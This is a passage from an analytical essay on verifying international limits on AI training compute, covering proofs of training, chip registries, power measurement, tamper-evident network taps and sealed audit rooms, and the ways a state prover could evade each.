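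This also explains most of the difference between 500,000 times for a complete proof and 10 percent for the sampling protocol. A complete proof leaves P a negligible chance of getting away with a single false step. The sampling protocol gives up that guarantee, so the two figures shouldn't be compared as if both methods provided the same assurance.

Chip errors can also make an honest P fail V's checks. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. When P repeats an affected step, the error doesn't recur, so the hashes don't match. If V samples 1 percent of the steps, it should expect between one and ten failures even if P is honest.

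Real chip faults can also cause failures, so V can't treat every failure as proof of cheating, and P can blame its chips for a deliberate change, just as it could blame a broken disk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for statistical patterns, since real faults should be random or cluster around failing parts, but they leave the tests as an open problem. The two states could agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate, but P could then cheat within whatever part of that allowance real faults didn't use.

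### The cheaper witness

V's own tap is the expensive version of the outside witness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a cheaper one, in which P uses network cards that contain a small processor. Signed firmware on the card hashes the traffic, and the card signs the hashes with a key that identifies the device. P could use this method on existing clusters without letting V install anything.

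The evidence then depends on the same kind of key, certificate and firmware as an accelerator's attestation. P could extract the key at level 1 or keep a copy at level 3, then sign hashes of traffic that never crossed the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this option weaker against tampering with firmware or the supply chain. They recommend it for early adopters but say that a system meant to withstand well-resourced opponents needs physical taps.

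Even with a forged network record, P would still have to prove each sampled step correctly, whatever chips it used. But V would lose its independent count of steps and the evidence that the declared machines did the declared work. P could publish hashes for a modest run it had carried out elsewhere while the machines in the declared building trained something else.

The cards may also be too slow. Nvidia's BlueField-3 lacks the hashing circuit that the BlueField-2 had, so it has to hash in software at about 10 gigabytes a second, while a 400-gigabit link carries up to 50 gigabytes a second.

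## Undeclared computing, and the outside measurements that proofs need

Suppose the prover, P, gives the verifier, V, a complete proof of its 90-day run on 10,000 accelerators, and V's program accepts it. V then knows that the agreed procedure and the committed data produce the published model. P can still cheat in several ways without lying about how it trained that model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

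The proof would look exactly the same if P had also trained a second model on chips it never reported.

P may also have done the work at a different time or place than it declared. It could, for example, have trained the published model on another cluster a year earlier and kept the files. The 10,000 accelerators would then be free to train something else during the declared 90 days. V can prevent an early start by announcing a random number on the first day and making P generate the initial weights from it. V can also demand commitments to the weights during the run, but P could meet both demands from a different building.

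The proof doesn't reveal how much computing P used in total either. If each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the declared run takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure leaves out experiments, failed attempts and any computing used to produce the data. P could train a larger model in secret, have it write a large collection of texts, and commit to those texts as the dataset for the declared run, all without falsifying any declared step.

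A proof of training also doesn't show which model P uses afterwards. P's ministries could run the secret model while V studies the published one. To rule this out, V would need evidence about the answers P's machines produce from day to day.

### A prover with its own foundries

At level 1, the foreign chipmaker knows roughly how many accelerators it sold to P, although smuggling makes the number less certain. At level 3, the designer, the foundry and the customers all answer to P's government, and nobody else has the sales records. If V's count of the 812,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in 2025 were 1 percent too low, V would miss about 8,100 chips, more than enough for large-scale use as Baker and colleagues define it.

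P can also understate how fast its chips are. The share of its computing that this hides is

h = 1 − s/t

where s is the speed P declares and t is the true speed. Suppose P declares that each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations a second, but the true figure is 500 trillion. Then h is 20 percent, and the declared run takes 72 days instead of 90. In the other 18 days, the 10,000 accelerators could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly eight times the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

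V shouldn't rely on the vendor's data sheet, since the vendor may be colluding with P. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with a known one, or stripping the chip down and scanning its features. V could then count the circuits that multiply and add, and multiply their number by the clock rate to estimate the chip's peak operations per second. This is much easier than looking for a trojan, because P would have to hide a fifth of the chip's arithmetic circuits rather than a few altered cells. P could still use better cooling to run its own chips at a higher clock rate than it declares.

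Attestation leaves the same gap as proofs. Even if V had generated every key itself and no one could steal them, it would receive reports only from the chips on its list, so attestation would not reveal an undeclared chip that signs nothing.

One possible answer is to build accelerators with a lock that blocks unapproved work, or that slows the chip unless it regularly receives a signed permit. P would gain little from a secret cluster of such chips, but this works only if P can't make chips without the lock. Baker and colleagues point out that the lock gives technical assurance only after someone has tracked down the foundries, and perhaps the older clusters, by less technical means. A state at level 3 could leave the lock out of one production batch, while a country that buys all its accelerators abroad might have no way around it.

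### Counting chips at the foundry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an international directory of who owns each AI chip. Shavit argued that monitoring production was feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Cameras would monitor the key machines in each plant. An international group of governments would then track the unfinished wafers through cutting and packaging, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips to confirm that their registered owners still had them.

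V would have to count finished chips and not just wafers. Suppose a plant processes 2,000 wafers a month, with 60 large accelerator chips on each, for a total of 120,000 chips. If P reports that half of them work when 60 percent do, it gains 12,000 unrecorded accelerators a month. V's inspectors would need to test the rejects or watch P destroy them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Data centres may be hard to detect, and improvements in *distributed training* increasingly let several sites work as one. They describe chips that would attest to their location by responding to servers around the world, which could use the delay to estimate how far away each chip is. However, anyone with a chip's key could fake its location, including a level 3 state that had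 kept a copy of the key.

A directory is complete only if V knows about every foundry. Shavit assumes that other countries can detect a new one, for example by tracking the supply of lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers. This is reasonable while P imports these machines, but less so as P learns to build its own.

Older chips are another gap. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might not be able to locate. Together with less efficient consumer hardware, these chips set a minimum size for any training run the system could reliably detect. That minimum has presumably risen, since Nvidia alone shipped 2.2 million accelerators to China in 2025. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could find out where many existing chips are and who owns them.

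The inspections seem feasible. With 10 million chips in the world, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs take many more checks to catch. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations requires 60 checks a year, but catching a run of 3.1 × 10²³, the size of GPT-3's training, requires 24,300.

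These estimates assume that each chip's firmware saves a fingerprint of the model's weights about once every ten days. Shavit acknowledges that this is harder to trust if the chipmaker colludes with the prover. At level 3, P's own company signs the firmware, so an inspection would confirm only that the chip was where it should be.

### Measuring power

V can try to account for all the computing in a data centre it knows about. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with *analog sensors*, which measure physical quantities such as power and temperature. Each compares the use V can measure with the use that P's verified declarations explain.

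The simplest method counts the hours for which chips are active. V calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

where *utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. In the example, 10,000 accelerators running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If their peak speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second and P's utilisation is 40 percent, the declared run explains all of them.

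But if P's engineers reach 50 percent, the run needs only 17.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million equal 2,000 accelerators working in secret for the whole 90 days. V could assume 50 percent to be safe, but then an honest P that reaches only 40 percent can't explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that V could help P's engineers become more efficient. They accept that this would give technology to a rival, though the gain would be limited because training already often reaches about 50 percent.

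V could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. With a meter, V can easily tell whether a rack that P reports as idle is busy. To estimate the operations on a rack that is supposed to be busy, V has to know how much energy each operation takes, which depends on the number format, memory use, clock speed and the weather. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so P could blame extra power use on repetition. The agreement could limit this repetition.

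In the third method, V runs the declared work on similar chips and compares how their power use rises and falls over time with the pattern from P's chips. P might find a way to finish the work in fewer hours while keeping the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is possible. At level 3, V would also have to get its comparison chips from P, which could supply less efficient ones than it uses itself.

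Keeping measurement errors as small as possible would require roughly one sensor per accelerator, or millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does little harm. They are therefore poorly suited to a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which is only about 3 percent of the declared run's computation. They also can't cover buildings that V doesn't know about.

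### Looking for hidden buildings and people who know about them

Satellites can photograph new buildings, and infrared images show the heat that data centres give off. A cluster of 10,000 modern accelerators uses very roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. A site that size is noticeable, but many factories use as much power. P could put the cluster underground, under water or inside an existing industrial site, or spread the work over several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so V may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

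Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement because a determined state can evade them. Evasion is risky, though, because few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and someone at one of them might reveal the project. V could also look for unexplained purchases of specialised equipment, compare an organisation's spending with its stated activities, and visit declared sites during construction to check for hidden rooms. P could forge its financial records, but its accountants and suppliers would then know things P wanted to keep secret.

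Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest the agreement require P to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building V controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so P couldn't tell who had reported something. V could also ask staff whether P's declarations match what they know, under rules that keep them from revealing other secrets.

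Suppose 300 people know about a secret run and each has a 1 percent chance of telling V in a given year. If these chances are independent, V has a 95 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26 percent. P will choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell each as little as possible, so the true chance may be far lower. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes work, and expect them to work less well if AI systems take over more of the engineering. Even then, the officials who order the violation would still know about it, and so might the people who build and maintain the data centres.

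Intelligence services can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without P's cooperation. But their findings are hard to use in public, and a third state may be unable to confirm them. None of the estimates for satellites, whistleblowers or spying gives V a firm upper limit on how much computing P could hide.

### Taps that neither side has to take on trust

Another proposal deals with the machines P does declare. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how two states could monitor existing AI hardware without a chip they both trust. Each state relies only on processors it trusts. The parts that both must accept, such as glass fibres, one-way links and enclosures, are simple enough for both to inspect.

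Evidence collection works as follows:

1. The states draw a boundary around a group of P's servers, perhaps with a few hundred accelerators, and allow only monitored links to cross it.
2. A *passive optical splitter* copies the traffic on each link. In its simplest form, two glass fibres are in contact at their cores, so that part of the light passes from one to the other. The splitter contains no electronics, and engineers can examine it with a microscope.
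3. The copy goes to a network tap with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. The tap hashes groups of data packets without interpreting their contents.
4. The hashes travel to V over another fibre, and a second splitter gives P the same signal. P recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
5. P stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and records which hashes belong to which piece of work.

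V's tap might hide a message in the timing of its signal or in tiny changes to the light. To prevent this, P's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches. That equipment could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to V's device for comparison.

Ordinary network taps are an established product. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that does the necessary hashing, but considers the research problem mostly solved. Nobody has yet built the whole system. The aim is to keep its cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent, and to install everything within weeks or months.

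The taps work best for identifying the model that P is using, because questions and answers cross the boundary in a form that V can later match to a particular model. Training is harder to check because the accelerators constantly exchange huge tables of numbers. One option is to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster. The taps would then capture the data going in and the saved weights coming out, and V would presumably depend on P's records for the steps between. The other option is to tap the fast links inside the cluster, probably taking random samples of the traffic. Engineers at Amodo Design are still investigating whether passive splitters work reliably at those speeds.

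### A secret run inside the boundary

P might try to train a second model on the monitored machines and get the results out without using a monitored link. Computers leak signals through radio waves, power cables and sound. Cankaya suggests filters, enclosures and jamming to limit these leaks to less than a thousand bits a second, because stopping them completely would be much harder.

At a thousand bits a second, P would need about 205 years to smuggle out a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. But in 90 days it could send nearly a gigabyte, enough for a model with about half a billion weights or a lot of text. If P mainly wanted a secret model to solve a few scientific problems, it could leave the model inside and send out only the answers.

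V can look for such a model with *memory challenges*. It fills the machines' memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight time limit. If P has kept part of the memory for something else, some of the data will be missing or will have to come from another machine. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

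This method also depends on knowing how much memory the chip actually has. If P's accelerator has more memory than its data sheet states, P can store V's random data and still have room for part of a model. V would therefore also have to open a sample of chips and measure their memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's, so the timing figures justify running the experiment but don't prove that the method works.

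Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction for machines that only answer questions. P would divide its accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones leading out. The slow links could carry text but not the updates that groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. P would have to do its permitted training on other machines.

### Auditing in a sealed room

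V receives only hashes, so it can't judge the work from them. In Cankaya's design, V later picks some of the hashes at random, and P has to deliver the matching traffic to a sealed room in P's data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters, including one that P trusts, one that V trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Ideally the clusters have different hardware and software, so that they don't share flaws.

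Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, then reconstructs the declared work and reruns it. It then checks that the result matches what P's machines produced and that the work followed the rules. The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. If they agree that the checks passed, V receives little more than the list of hashes it asked about. Any disagreement blocks the release and starts an investigation.

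A small trusted processor isn't fast enough to repeat the work of a modern AI model. Cankaya therefore lets it send the inputs, but not P's claimed result, to an untrusted accelerator. The trusted processor then compares the accelerator's result with P's. A rigged accelerator can't just copy P's result if it has no access to it.

This protection is weaker if P made the accelerator, because P also supplies the inputs. P could hide the expected answer in the data or the weights and build its chip to find it there. V would be safer using accelerators from its own suppliers, or several kinds of accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest that P convert its program to run on V's hardware. V could also imitate P's chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which limits this method to very small samples.

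The number of checks V needs doesn't depend on the size of P's fleet. If V makes 3,000 random checks and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the records are false. This assumes that a check always detects a false record and that the taps captured everything. Rare violations could still go undetected, such as a single false training step that swaps the model.

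### Replacing the room with proofs

Cankaya thinks zero-knowledge proofs could later replace the sealed room. P would prove that the traffic behind a chosen hash came from the declared computation, and V's programmable machines would never handle P's secrets. The taps would still be needed, because they tie the proof to a particular group of machines at a particular time. The sampling protocol of June 2026 combines proofs and taps in a similar way for training.

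Proofs may already be fast enough to check samples of a model's everyday use. The existing system zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In Cankaya's example, P has 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. If P sets aside 100 of them for proofs, they can cover about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof passes, V can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules, which still allows for almost 4.8 million violations.

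Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, so P would need 1,000 GPUs for the same assurance. The estimate extends a trend measured on much smaller models. It also leaves out the accelerator's exact rounding, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the tap recorded.

### How the sealed room differs from a neutral cluster

Earlier proposals also had V repeat parts of P's work, but on machines that both sides trusted. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" with no outside connections. P would bring in its data, settings and saved weights, which would have to match hashes it had already handed over. The cluster would repeat short segments of the training and report whether they were correct. Scher and Thiergart propose a mutually trusted data centre for the same purpose. It would help V check a register of what P's chips had been doing, to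 show that too few chip-hours were left for a forbidden run. They call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order".

| Proposal | Source of the evidence | Machines that repeat the work | Main opening for a level 3 prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Fingerprints of the weights, saved by the chips | One cluster that both sides trust | Firmware signed by its own chip company |
| Scher and Thiergart | P's register of chip use | One data centre that all parties trust | False chip speeds and missing chips |
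| Cankaya | Hashes from network taps | Three clusters, each trusted by one party | Signals that avoid the taps |

Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which V supplies and operates the machines while P controls the surrounding building and everything that leaves it. This is simpler than running three clusters, but P has to let V's computers handle its model without having a machine of its own to check their output.

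Cankaya's version suits a prover at level 3 better than the other two versions because its evidence doesn't come from P's chips, and V never has to trust a cluster that P helped build. But it needs more equipment, and any of the three parties can delay a result by making its cluster's output differ from the others'.

### Objections to the low-trust design

P may fear the sealed room more than V does, since V's programmable computers handle P's weights and data there. V's cluster could leak one bit to V with each deliberate error, because V would learn that the release had failed. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, after which the states would investigate. The room might hold only three racks, so P could guard it much more heavily than a whole data centre. But P would need such a room in every monitored facility, or a secure way to carry its data to a shared one.

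P also encrypts much of its traffic, so the taps may record only scrambled data. P could supply the keys inside the sealed room, but it would have to commit to them beforehand. Otherwise, with some ciphers, it could prepare traffic that decrypts to the real file with one key and to a harmless file with another.

False alarms could wreck the agreement. If V makes 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 fails by accident, the states will have about 110 failures to explain each year, and V might accuse an honest P of cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. The proposed answer is to test the system beforehand, learn which accidents are common, and agree on steps that each reveal more information until the cause is clear. Repeating a check on all three clusters would expose most mistakes made in the room,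 but it wouldn't explain an error in P's original calculation.

Because of rounding, training doesn't always repeat exactly. Shavit's answer was to accept a small difference. If P reports the weights W after a segment and the neutral cluster gets W′, the segment passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

meaning that the distance between the two sets of weights is below an agreed limit. The test comes from earlier research, and by 2023 others had already found ways to forge training records that pass its original version. Shavit hoped V could keep some of its tests secret, so that P wouldn't know what a forgery had to survive.

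Cankaya wants an exact match instead. P would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the work among chips and the number of requests processed together. With this information, a different processor can add the numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. Cankaya has demonstrated this for answers from Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that isn't yet efficient. Baker and colleagues describe another method, which is to run the model in whole numbers, fix all random choices and repeat complete batches. Both methods look workable for a model in use, but neither has been shown on a large training run, where thousands of accelerators add their results together.

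The main objection at level 3 is that the draft covers only sites V knows about, so P can build another data centre and never connect a tap to it. Supporters of the draft can reply that taps make cheating more expensive, because P can no longer cheat on the machines it already has. P would need a second set of chips, another power supply and more people who know the secret, all of which V could look for. This would deter a country that has to smuggle in every accelerator, but 10,000 more would be a modest expense for a state that makes hundreds of thousands a year. If P is such a state, V would need inspectors in its foundries before it could rely on the taps to verify a limit on all training.
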